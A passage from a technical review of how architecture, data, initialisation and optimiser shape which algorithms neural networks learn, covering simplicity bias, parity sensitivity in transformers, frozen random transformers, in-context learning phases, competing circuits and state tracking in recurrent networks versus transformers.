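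ReLU networks computed smooth, slowly varying functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both. ReLU is different because, for any positive $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

so enlarging a layer's weights and biases stretches its output without changing the shape. A tanh unit levels off for large inputs, so larger weights turn a gentle slope into a sharp step.

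Width did not affect the complexity. Layer normalization and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) lowered it, while multiplying internal quantities together, as attention does, raised it. Transformers contain both kinds of component. Teney and colleagues generated text from an untrained GPT-2 and found that the sequences were relatively repetitive. Replacing the standard activation function with ReLU made the sequences even simpler, while replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

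The preference also affected what networks learned in training. In one task, the network had to decide whether the remainder of a sum divided by $M$ fell in the lower part of its range. The smaller $M$ is, the faster the answer alternates as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the rule only for $M=10$. For $M=7$ and $M=4$, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues multiplied the input of each activation by a suitable constant, which had to be larger when the answer alternated faster.

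Other activations failed whatever the value of the constant, so matching the target's complexity is not enough. Starting weights alone do not explain the preference either. When Teney and colleagues began training from weights that computed a complex function, an architecture biased towards simple functions still didn't learn a complex one.

### Sensitivity in transformers

For strings of tokens, *average sensitivity* is a more convenient measure. It is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. On three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, a majority vote has 1.5, and a function that returns the first bit has 1. On $n$ bits, parity has $n$, majority grows like $\sqrt n$, and returning the first bit stays at 1.

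*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* contains a proof that a transformer that is sensitive to its inputs must also be sensitive to its weights. Take a transformer that answers $+1$ or $-1$, and move its weights a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction. Let $L_{\rho,n}$ be the average squared change in its output on strings of length $n$, and $as_n$ its average sensitivity. If the network is wide enough for its depth, then

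$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,L_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n}{n}\;-\;\text{(a term that shrinks exponentially with width)}$$

For parity, the fraction is 1, the same change as if every output became zero. For majority and the first bit, it tends to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect difficulty with either function.

At any fixed string length, a transformer that computes parity still does so after a small enough change to its weights. But the change it can tolerate shrinks as strings get longer, so the weight settings that compute parity become isolated points. This helps explain why parity takes up a small share of a transformer's weight space, and gradient steps can easily overshoot such points. Recurrent networks learn parity readily and generalize to longer strings, so the difficulty is specific to the architecture. The sensitivity to small weight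 changes also disappears if the transformer uses a scratchpad.

### Transformers with frozen random interiors

An untrained transformer with random weights rarely computes anything useful. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, asked whether useful computations are already available inside it if the inputs are encoded and the outputs read in the right way. They froze all attention and MLP weights at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a prediction.

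They used four tasks:

- adding two numbers modulo 199,
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input, among up to 30 pairs,
- adding two ten-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order,
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs for two-layer networks. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

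| Task | Frozen transformer, width 1,024 | Frozen transformer, width 16 | Fully trained transformer, width 1,024 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 53.0% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide frozen transformer solved every task. Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained transformer's lower score on parentheses to imperfect training settings.

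They take the comparison with LSTMs as evidence of a bias specific to transformers, but the comparison rests almost entirely on decimal addition and doesn't show what an LSTM with a frozen interior could do. A different control is more informative about attention. When they replaced attention with a plain running sum over earlier tokens, a transformer of width 512 found the right value only 17.7% of the time and scored 26.4% on decimal addition.

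The frozen networks also resembled trained ones internally. In the task of finding a value, their heads showed the attention pattern of an induction head, although the attention weights never changed. In modular addition, the learned embeddings placed the numbers around circles, as they do in fully trained transformers. A circle suits this task because angles wrap around after a full turn, just as the sums do after 198.

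Zhong and Andreas explain the results by *subspace selection*. Random matrices act haphazardly on 1,024 dimensions, but the embeddings can confine the tokens to a few directions in which the matrices happen to be useful. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the frozen network's embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained one. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the computation was not confined to a small group of neurons. A network of width 16 has few directions to choose from, which is consistent with its poor results.

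This also predicts where the method should fail. In a test of that prediction, frozen transformers of width 512 were trained to imitate other random transformers, and their error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network went from 12 to 16 and then to 32. Frozen networks also memorized poorly. In a task with 262,144 arbitrary associations, a fully trained network of width 128 memorized 80.5% and a frozen one 4.5%. This is partly because the frozen network had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored less in each of them (0.41 bits against 2.88). On simple children's stories, a frozen network with about 10 million trainable weights did only as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million.

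These experiments measure how far an algorithm is from initialization, not what share of weight space implements it. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, accuracy on new modular sums was 0.4%, about chance. The algorithm is therefore not common among random networks, but training can reach it without changing any interior weights. In that sense, these algorithms are very close to the transformer's initialization. Zhong and Andreas acknowledge that it is an open question whether full training takes the same route.

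### Learning one unit at a time

Training can also favour simple solutions because it reaches them first. In many networks the loss stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly and then levels off, as it does when induction heads form. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces such stages to *saddles*. A saddle, like the top of a mountain pass, is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss would still fall in some direction.

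In this theory, a solution is simpler if it uses fewer units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. A wide network can reproduce any narrower network's solution by leaving its extra units at zero. If a one-unit network has reached its lowest possible loss, the gradient is also zero for a wider network that copies its solution this way. For the wider network, this point is usually a saddle, because using a second unit would lower the loss.

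Such a network also tends to remain narrow. Units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Real networks start with small random weights, which only approximate these patterns, so the theory has to explain why one unit grows while the others stay small.

The simplest example is a single weight that grows at a rate equal to its own square:

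$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^2,\qquad v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}$$

Suppose that two weights start at 0.010 and 0.008, and each grows at a rate equal to its square. The first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still only 0.038. If each weight grew in proportion to its size, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. Growth in linear attention resembles the squared case, because each weight in a head grows at a rate that depends on the product of the head's other weights. A head with a slight advantage at the start therefore grows much larger than the others. The network settles near a saddle point that needs only one head, and then another head grows rapidly.

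In networks whose units are linear in their weights, all the units grow together, and they grow fastest along the direction with the strongest correlation between inputs and outputs. If that correlation is twice as strong as the next one and both directions start at 0.001, the second direction has reached only about 0.03 when the first reaches 1.

What counts as simple therefore depends on the architecture. A simple solution has few independent directions in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few kernels in a convolutional network, and few heads in an attention layer.

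Zhang and colleagues derived predictions from the two kinds of growth and confirmed them in simulations. Extra heads shorten the plateaus in linear attention, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together. Extra units have almost no effect on the plateaus in a linear network. Making all the correlations in the data equally strong removes the later plateaus in a linear network but only shortens them in linear attention.

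They also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The intermediate plateau was longer for 3 and 5, which look alike, than for 0 and 1. In the linear network, the strength of the correlation that governs this plateau was 1.38 for the first pair and 3.90 for the second.

The analysis relies on fairly strong assumptions. It treats training as a continuous flow and explains growth only in two-layer networks with small starting weights. Even for those networks, the argument that training moves from each saddle to the next is partly heuristic. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect tanh networks to follow the pattern in general. They offer simulations and a conjecture for deep networks, including transformers.

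This account doesn't contradict the evidence from random weights, because the two mostly concern different conditions. Mingard and colleagues used wide networks with ordinary starting weights and stopped when the training error first reached zero. Saddles matter most when the starting weights are very small. Neither set of experiments shows which effect dominates in a large language model. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* attributes much of these models' recent progress to biases that the optimiser adds to those of the untrained network.

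### One algorithm or a class of functions?

Most of these results are about functions, so they cannot distinguish between two algorithms that produce the same outputs. Most measures of closeness have the same limitation. Low sensitivity does not even identify a single function, since many functions have it, including returning the first bit and taking a majority vote.

For example, earlier studies found that fully trained transformers solve modular addition with either of two algorithms, known as Clock and Pizza. Clock adds the two numbers' angles on a circle, while Pizza uses the midpoint between their points. Both give the right answer for every pair of numbers. Zhong and Andreas applied two diagnostic scores to their frozen networks and interpreted the result as consistent with something like Clock. Testing the forecast claim requires this kind of evidence, but here it comes from indirect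 scores on a single task.

The theory of saddles could in principle distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, because its predictions depend on how many units each one uses. For parity in a shallow ReLU network, counting needs fewer units than the template method, so the theory would predict that a network adding one unit at a time learns counting first. However, the theory doesn't guarantee that training on parity passes through the sequence of saddles this prediction requires.

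### When the simplest solution is wrong

A preference for simplicity helps only if the intended solution is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the answer, and ranked each feature by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, each of 50 features predicts the answer perfectly on its own. A single threshold on the first feature separates the two classes, while along each of the others the classes alternate in five bands, so a boundary needs four pieces.

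Trained networks used only the first of the 50 features. When Shah and colleagues shuffled that feature's values between examples, performance fell to chance, but shuffling the other 49 did not change it. Networks trained on images that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck also relied only on the digit. A network like this is easy to fool because a small change to one feature can reverse its answer. It also stays confident when all the other features contradict the one it uses.

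The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while the banded features still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. This goes beyond the preference claim, which concerns only algorithms that fit the data equally well. Combining several networks, or training them on deliberately altered inputs, did not reliably solve the problem.

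These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that earlier studies used such data because it is hard to define a "feature" in natural images. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also cause harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can treat groups unequally even in balanced data, if one group is more complex for the network to learn. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that simple methods have long failed to solve, and uses a deliberately weak network to detect shortcuts in a dataset.

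Changing the architecture can also change which feature a network learns. Teney and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits next to a coloured band, with labels that followed both the digit and the colour. They again used tanh, Gaussian and sine activations and varied the constant in front of them. With a small constant, untrained networks were simple and trained networks relied on the colour. Trained networks recognised the digit best with a medium constant, and their accuracy on the digit fell again with a large one. So the complexity of the untrained network tracked which feature training would favour, but Teney and colleagues could not calculate the best constant from the task and had to train networks to find it.

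## When several algorithms fit the data, what decides between them?

Changing a network's activation function can change what it learns, but so can factors outside the architecture. In several recent experiments, researchers trained the same network many times while varying the data, starting weights or optimiser, then worked out which algorithm it had learned.

### Recognising a stored task or estimating a new one

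If the training prompts for in-context regression use only a limited set of hidden rules, the network can either store the rules and work out which one fits the examples in the prompt, or estimate the rule from scratch for each prompt, as ridge regression does.

Suppose the only slopes in training are 2 and 5, the labels have noise of variance 1, and a prompt contains the single example (1, 2.6). The best estimate from the stored slopes is about 2.2. Ridge regression with a penalty of $w^2$ gives 1.3, which is worse if the true slope is 2. But if a new prompt has a slope of 3, more examples bring the ridge regression estimate closer to 3, while the estimate from a network that relies on its stored slopes approaches 2.

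In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) credit Raventós and colleagues with finding in 2023 that the number of training rules decides which algorithm a transformer learns. Transformers trained on few rules could only use the ones they had stored, and they learned to handle new rules only when the number of training rules passed a threshold.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two strategies in regression, classification and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. With an intermediate number of training tasks, transformers first generalised to new tasks, then lost this ability with further training, an effect known as *transience*.

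Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects by a trade-off between loss and complexity. Storing every task usually gives a lower training loss, but it is a more complex strategy, and its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The simpler strategy therefore has the advantage until the transformer has trained long enough for the lower loss to outweigh the extra complexity. With three fitted constants, their model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used for fitting. Using the model requires no access to the weights, but researchers must specify the two strategies in advance, and the model doesn't identify the circuits that carry them out.

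### Four phases in one small transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) identified the circuits for a similar task. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains, each with ten states. The network can estimate the next state from the sequence alone, using counts of single states (1-Gen) or of neighbouring pairs (2-Gen). It can also use single states (1-Mem) or pairs (2-Mem) to identify which stored chain produced the sequence, then look up that chain's probabilities. The architecture can carry out all four strategies, and $K$ determines which appear.

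| Number of training chains | Strategies in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 1-Gen, abruptly 2-Gen, eventually 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 | 1-Gen, then 2-Gen permanently |

The upper boundary is an extrapolation. The time before 2-Mem replaces 2-Gen grows steeply with $K$, and the fitted curve becomes infinite near $K = 7{,}000$. Another estimate, based on the fraction of chains the network memorises, puts the boundary at about 5,000.

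The two strategies based on pairs use different circuits. 2-Gen uses an induction head, while 2-Mem uses what Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*. In 2-Mem, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The last MLP combines the average with the current state to produce the probabilities. When the researchers replaced the average from one chain's sequence with the average from another's, the network predicted as if the sequence came from the second chain. This is causal evidence that the network uses the average to identify the chain.

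The lower boundary is the result of a race between circuits. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The gradient that improves $a$ is multiplied by $\vartheta$, and the gradient that improves $b$ by $1-\vartheta$, so if $\vartheta$ reaches 0.9, the factor for $b$ is only 0.1. The circuit that predicts better early in training can therefore end up dominating, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

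Adding chains slows memorisation but hardly affects how long an induction head takes to form, so the induction head forms first when $K$ is large enough. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly each one develops. Weakening the gradient on attention to the previous state slowed the induction head and roughly doubled the boundary, with no change to the architecture. Giving the last MLP the identity of the chain sped up memorisation and raised the boundary about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks with $K=94$ that differed only in random seed. Some formed an induction head early, while others never did in 50,000 training steps.

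An incidental correlation in the data helps the induction head start to form. The head's two attention patterns reduce the loss only in combination, so a rough calculation suggests that training could just as easily push both in the wrong direction. A more careful calculation finds a small push in the right direction, because in random chains the next state is slightly more likely than chance to match the state two steps before it. This favours attention to the previous state, although the finished circuit does not use the correlation. When Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation from the data, attention to the previous state grew, as they had predicted, with the square of training time instead of linearly.

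The upper boundary depends on the architecture. In a reduced model of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP lowered the boundary by a factor of ten. Widening the averaged vector raised the boundary roughly exponentially, until the vector reached the 100 dimensions needed to hold all of a chain's transition probabilities.

### Calculating the threshold from the data

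Cagnetta and Christensen derived a threshold with no fitted constants for a simpler task. Each document has one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the $K$ words in the vocabulary. The words of a document are independent draws from its topic. For a topic never seen in training, the best prediction after $t$ words is

$$P(\text{next word}=a)=\frac{(\text{earlier occurrences of }a)+1}{t+K}$$

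For the training topics, the best method is to work out the topic from the words so far and use its stored probabilities.

The two methods need different amounts of data because they have different numbers of quantities to learn. The first is essentially a linear map from word counts to probabilities, with $K^2$ entries, while the second requires about $DK$ stored probabilities. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that the methods become available after roughly

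$$\text{new topics: } \frac{K^2}{2G}\ \text{words}\qquad\qquad \text{stored topics: } DK\ \text{words}$$

where $G$ is the average reduction in loss that the first method achieves over a uniform guess. With 32 words in the vocabulary, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, $G$ is about 0.23. The first method then appears after about 2,200 words, or 17 documents, and the second after about 16,400 words, or 128 documents. With far fewer than about 70 topics, the order reverses and the network has no period of general in-context learning.

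One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely across different vocabularies and numbers of topics. The forecast scores each method by counting what it has to learn. However, it predicts only behaviour, and its formulas contain only properties of the data. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the network's size or training. The upper boundary that Gibson and colleagues found is one such limit.

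They also object to calling the second method memorisation, because it stores the topics rather than the documents and works on new documents about those topics. Memorising individual training examples is a different failure, which Bai and Huang observed in their simplified attention layer. The layer's test loss rose during training when there were few training prompts and fell steadily when there were many.

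The kind of variety in the training tasks matters as well as the amount. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, trained linear attention on regression rules from several groups that shared some directions. The network learned faster than when a single group covered all the same directions. It also handled any rule that combined the training directions, including combinations that never occurred in training, but not rules that required other directions.

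### Twenty-eight directions for the weights

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how circuits compete during training. In the tasks it studies, a transformer predicts the next token from short blocks of earlier tokens. These tasks include the standard induction task and versions that need several lookups in a row. Some tokens also come in fixed pairs that the network can memorise, as "Alan" is often followed by "Turing" in computer science books. Answering from these memorised associations is called *in-weights learning*.

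The main result follows from the symmetry of the data. Relabelling the tokens while keeping the pairs together produces equally likely data, so the average gradient cannot favour particular tokens. A head that compares tokens can therefore learn only two relations, "the same token" and "its usual partner". The blocks start at random positions, so with two-token blocks a head can learn only two relations between positions, "the same position" and "one position back".

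For a two-layer model with one head per layer, this leaves 28 directions in which the weights can move:

- The first layer has four, one for each relation.
- The second layer has sixteen. Its query can use either the original token or what the first head copied, and so can its key, which gives $2\times4\times2$ combinations.
- The output has eight. It can read a token from four places in the residual stream and return either that token or its partner.

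Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights start as a combination of these directions, gradient descent keeps them in the set of such combinations. They also found in experiments that random starting weights became more and more aligned with this set, but they don't prove that training pulls weights from outside the set towards it.

The proof relies on six assumptions:

- The memorised pairs are interchangeable.
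- Each block has a random position.
- Rare tokens, which have no partner, get new random vectors in every sequence.
- The vectors for tokens and positions are at right angles to each other.
- Each head has a single trainable matrix in place of separate key and query matrices.
- The value and projection matrices are fixed, and each head writes to its own part of the residual stream.

Fixing the value and projection matrices is the biggest simplification, and Musat and colleagues only sketch how to remove it. Merging the keys and queries could also matter, since it changes the stages of learning in linear attention. The theorem describes the average gradient over all possible data, but real training uses random batches.

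In a small model that met these architectural assumptions, most of the learning took place along four of the 28 directions. Three of them are the parts of an induction head, and the fourth outputs the current token's memorised partner. When the researchers deleted everything except the first three, accuracy on in-context questions was 75%, compared with 77% for the whole network. When they also deleted any one of the three, accuracy was at most 5%. The fourth direction alone gave 99% accuracy on memorised pairs.

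### In-weights learning slows in-context learning

The memorised answer needs only one direction, so training finds it first. After that, the examples it answers correctly provide almost no gradient for the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of tokens that are rare, and $f_v$ the fraction of common tokens that are followed by something other than their usual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that in-weights learning multiplies the average gradient for the induction head by

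$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

The first term covers rare tokens, which have no memorised partner. The second covers common tokens for which the memorised answer is wrong. If both fractions are 0.1, the factor is $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$, so the induction head receives about a fifth of the gradient it otherwise would. If both are zero, it receives none. The formula is exact only for a very large vocabulary and a fully learned set of pairs.

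Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long prompt, the gradient for the induction head is about $b$ times as large. Two circuits that the same architecture makes easy can therefore form at very different speeds because of how often tokens occur and repeat.

### Three circuits for the same algorithm

The starting weights matter most when several circuits would work equally well. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three circuits implement the same algorithm and use three weight directions, so they tie on program length and number of units.

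Musat and colleagues tested whether a network learns a particular circuit if that circuit's weights start out large. They varied two of the starting strengths: how strongly layer 2 matches what layer 1 copied, and how strongly layer 3 matches what layer 2 copied.

| Winning circuit | Starting weights that favoured it | Does the guess explain this? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | Strong matching between layers 2 and 3 | Yes |
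| Layers 1 and 3 | Strong matching between layers 1 and 2 | No, this circuit doesn't use it |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Strong matching between both pairs of layers | Only in part |

Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits that start in layer 1 help each other form because they share that layer's attention to the previous token. In their account, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. Strengthening it can suppress the circuit in layers 1 and 3, allowing the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. This explanation fits the training curves, but the experiment was narrow, restricting training to seven weight directions and varying the starting values of only two.

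Training also doesn't always stop at the smallest circuit. In deeper networks trained on two lookups in a row, Musat and colleagues found extra weight directions that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. An architectural default with the fewest possible directions would have described these networks only approximately.

### Two ways to sort

The circuit a network learns can also determine how it behaves on new inputs. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. Every network sorted such lists correctly. Removing the second attention layer did not reduce accuracy in some networks, but reduced it to about zero in others. Only the networks that used both attention layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

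In a long list, neighbouring values lie close together. The networks that relied on one attention layer had trouble telling such values apart and failed on runs of consecutive numbers even at the training length. In the other networks, the first attention layer mostly handled small gaps and the second handled large ones. The first layer also appeared to narrow the second layer's search by giving it an upper limit for the next number.

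When the weights in both attention layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks used both layers. Raising the second layer's starting scale to 0.013 increased this number to 100, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and develops first.

This result complicates the predictions based on RASP-L. Sorting has a short program, and the theory is right that transformers can learn to sort longer lists, but most networks with equal starting scales did not do so here. A rule that favours the fewest attention layers predicts generalization no better. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that used only one attention layer did better on longer lists.

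The architecture still had a large influence. With 256 possible numbers, every network with 32-dimensional vectors used both attention layers, and none with 80-dimensional vectors did. Gatmiry and colleagues think wider networks may be able to tell the numbers apart with smaller weights, which are easier to reach when training starts from small weights. That explanation agrees with the preference claim. But the difficulty of the data also mattered. Nearly all networks used one attention layer with 64 possible numbers, and most used both with 512.

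### The optimiser's own preferences

Gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, which often makes it pass from saddle to saddle. Muon, which developers have used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, changes this. It splits the gradient of a weight matrix into separate directions, each with its own strength, and makes all the strengths approximately equal:

$$G=USV^\top\quad\longrightarrow\quad UV^\top$$

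The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strength of each direction. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves a hundred times as far along the first direction as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* directly tests whether this affects the final solution. A network with only linear layers had to translate four items from seven input formats into seven output formats through a shared middle layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations, and gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon both fitted these perfectly. The network trained by gradient descent also got the other combinations right, and its middle layer used only about four directions. The network trained by simplified Muon used many more directions and failed on most of the unseen combinations. The architecture, the data and the final training loss were the same, so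 the optimiser decided which solution the network learned.

A two-layer softmax transformer showed a similar difference. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), it could also count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but it could not when trained with Muon. The SGD network relied mainly on one attention head, while the Muon network used both about equally.

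Learning strong patterns first isn't always an advantage. The same paper describes images in which a handwritten digit and a single pixel each indicate the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned to recognise the digit better than Muon did. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on it and Muon did better. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes research in which SGD's simplicity bias made networks less reliable on changed data and Adam was more robust. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) favours Muon, as its title indicates, but compares it with Adam rather than SGD.

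The optimiser also affects what "smallest weights" means. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) analyses simplified versions of both optimisers. The version of Adam reaches the solution whose largest single weight is smallest, while the version of Muon minimises the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Suppose that two matrices fit the data equally well:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.8\\0.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

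The largest weight is 1 in $A$ and 0.8 in $B$, so the first measure favours $B$. But $A$ stretches no vector, while $B$ can stretch one to 1.6 times its length, so the second measure favours $A$. A forecast based on weight norm must therefore specify the optimiser as well as the architecture.

Mingard and colleagues found that the optimiser had only small effects when they trained networks to tell odd from even digits. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence on Muon. They compared the networks' answers on images like those in training, whereas the Muon tests used combinations of formats and an unseen counting step, chosen to reveal differences that the training data leave open.

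### What remains for the architecture to decide

The architecture does limit which algorithms a network can learn. Cagnetta and Christensen note that the crossover from in-context to specialised predictions never appeared in an earlier study of linear attention, because that model cannot represent the specialised solution exactly. In the Markov chain task, the capacity of the last MLP limits how many chains a network can store, however long it trains.

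Listing every candidate algorithm is hard. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average over the whole sequence, which makes an induction head impossible. When the vectors were wide enough, the transformer could still generalise to new chains, because the task recognition head can also estimate pair statistics directly. Anyone who had listed the induction head as the only way to generalise would have wrongly predicted failure.

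How far the architecture determines the algorithm depends on the task. For sorting with 256 possible numbers, using vectors of 32 or 80 dimensions determined which algorithm every network learned, at least with the usual starting weights. In the Markov chain task, the same transformer could learn either an induction head or a task recognition head, and predicting which would require knowing the number of chains and the length of training. Near the lower boundary, the result also depends on the random seed, and without it one could predict only a probability.

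## Do different architectures learn different algorithms for the same task?

Experiments that vary the data, the starting weights or the optimiser show how much the learned algorithm can differ within one architecture. The reverse experiment changes the architecture but keeps the task the same, to see whether the algorithm changes too.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether different architectures learn different algorithms. In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures on in-context tasks such as linear regression. These included two transformers, recurrent networks, convolutional networks and state-space models (recurrent networks whose memory changes by a linear rule). All thirteen could learn the tasks. On the hardest version of regression, the two transformers and two newer designs, Mamba and RetNet, matched ridge regression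 when given 31 examples, the most they had seen in training. All four got worse with longer prompts, while two older recurrent networks remained competitive. Lee and colleagues measured only errors, so the four that matched ridge regression may or may not have learned the same algorithm.

### Keeping a running total

*State tracking* means keeping a record of something up to date as it changes, such as the position on a chessboard after each move. The main example in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) is adding a sequence of numbers modulo $m$, which is parity when $m=2$. A second task is combining a sequence of permutations of five objects, where the order matters.

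There are at least two natural ways to add eight numbers. One is to keep a running total, which takes seven additions in sequence. Another is to add neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those sums, and so on, which also takes seven additions but only three rounds. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) constructs weights with which a recurrent network keeps a running total, taking one step per number, and a deep MLP adds in pairs, using about $\log_2 k$ layers for $k$ numbers. These constructions don't show which method either network learns.

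Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that recurrent networks should tend to learn the running total. A recurrent network passes only its hidden state from one step to the next, so it has to use each number as it arrives. A transformer can look back at the whole input at any point, so it has less need to learn a single reusable step. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the tendency to learn such a step an "induction bias", after induction in mathematical proofs (unrelated to induction heads).

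One of their recurrent networks, the dense state-space model, is especially well suited to the task. It updates its hidden state by

$$h_t=A_{x_t}h_{t-1}$$

where the matrix $A_{x_t}$ depends on the current input. To add modulo 5, the matrix for the number 2 only needs to rotate the state by two fifths of a turn, and the matrix for 4 by four fifths. After both, the state has turned by six fifths, which is the same as one fifth, and the answer is 1. Two dimensions are enough for sequences of any length.

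Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set from which each architecture could learn the task. A set counted as large enough if at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five random seeds each) reached a very low error on new sequences of the same lengths. The search took more than 200,000 training runs. The transformer had six layers, and the two main recurrent networks, an LSTM and the dense state-space model, had one each.

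They also varied how much help the networks received. In one version, a network was trained only on the final answer. In another, it learned to write out all the partial sums as a chain of thought after reading the input. In the third, it learned to give the partial sum as it read each number. The table shows the fewest training sequences needed to learn parity, with random lengths from 2 to 20.

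| Training signal | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Partial sums written after the input | 744 | 13,400 | Not learned |
| Partial sum at each input | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

The transformer does best when it can output its intermediate steps and refer back to them. The recurrent networks do worst with this format, probably because they have to recall the whole input after reading it. They do best when the labels match the running total at each point.

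The contrast is larger for addition modulo 5. With the same lengths, the transformer needs 1,700 sequences if it writes the sums afterwards and 2 million if it gives them at each input. Ebrahimi and colleagues' figures differ by a factor of about 1,200, or three orders of magnitude, though they call the difference one order of magnitude. When the sums are given at each input, the LSTM needs 80 sequences and the dense state-space model needs 10.

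### Does one length help with another?

A network that has learned a reusable step should need little extra data to handle several lengths at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this with a *sharing factor*:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{examples needed by separate networks, one for each length, added up}}{\text{examples needed by one network for all the lengths}}$$

A value well above 1 means that training on one length improves performance at others. A value near 1 means that combining lengths in training brings no benefit, and a value below 1 means that the lengths interfere with each other.

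For addition modulo 5, both recurrent networks had sharing factors far above 1, except when they had to write the sums after the input. The transformer's sharing factor was around 1 or lower in every format. It was lowest, at 0.28, in the format that suited the transformer best. In that format, the transformer needed about 30 examples to learn sequences of exactly ten numbers, but about 1,100 to learn all lengths from two to ten together. The pattern was similar for permutations and for transformers based on two newer designs, Llama 3 and Pythia.

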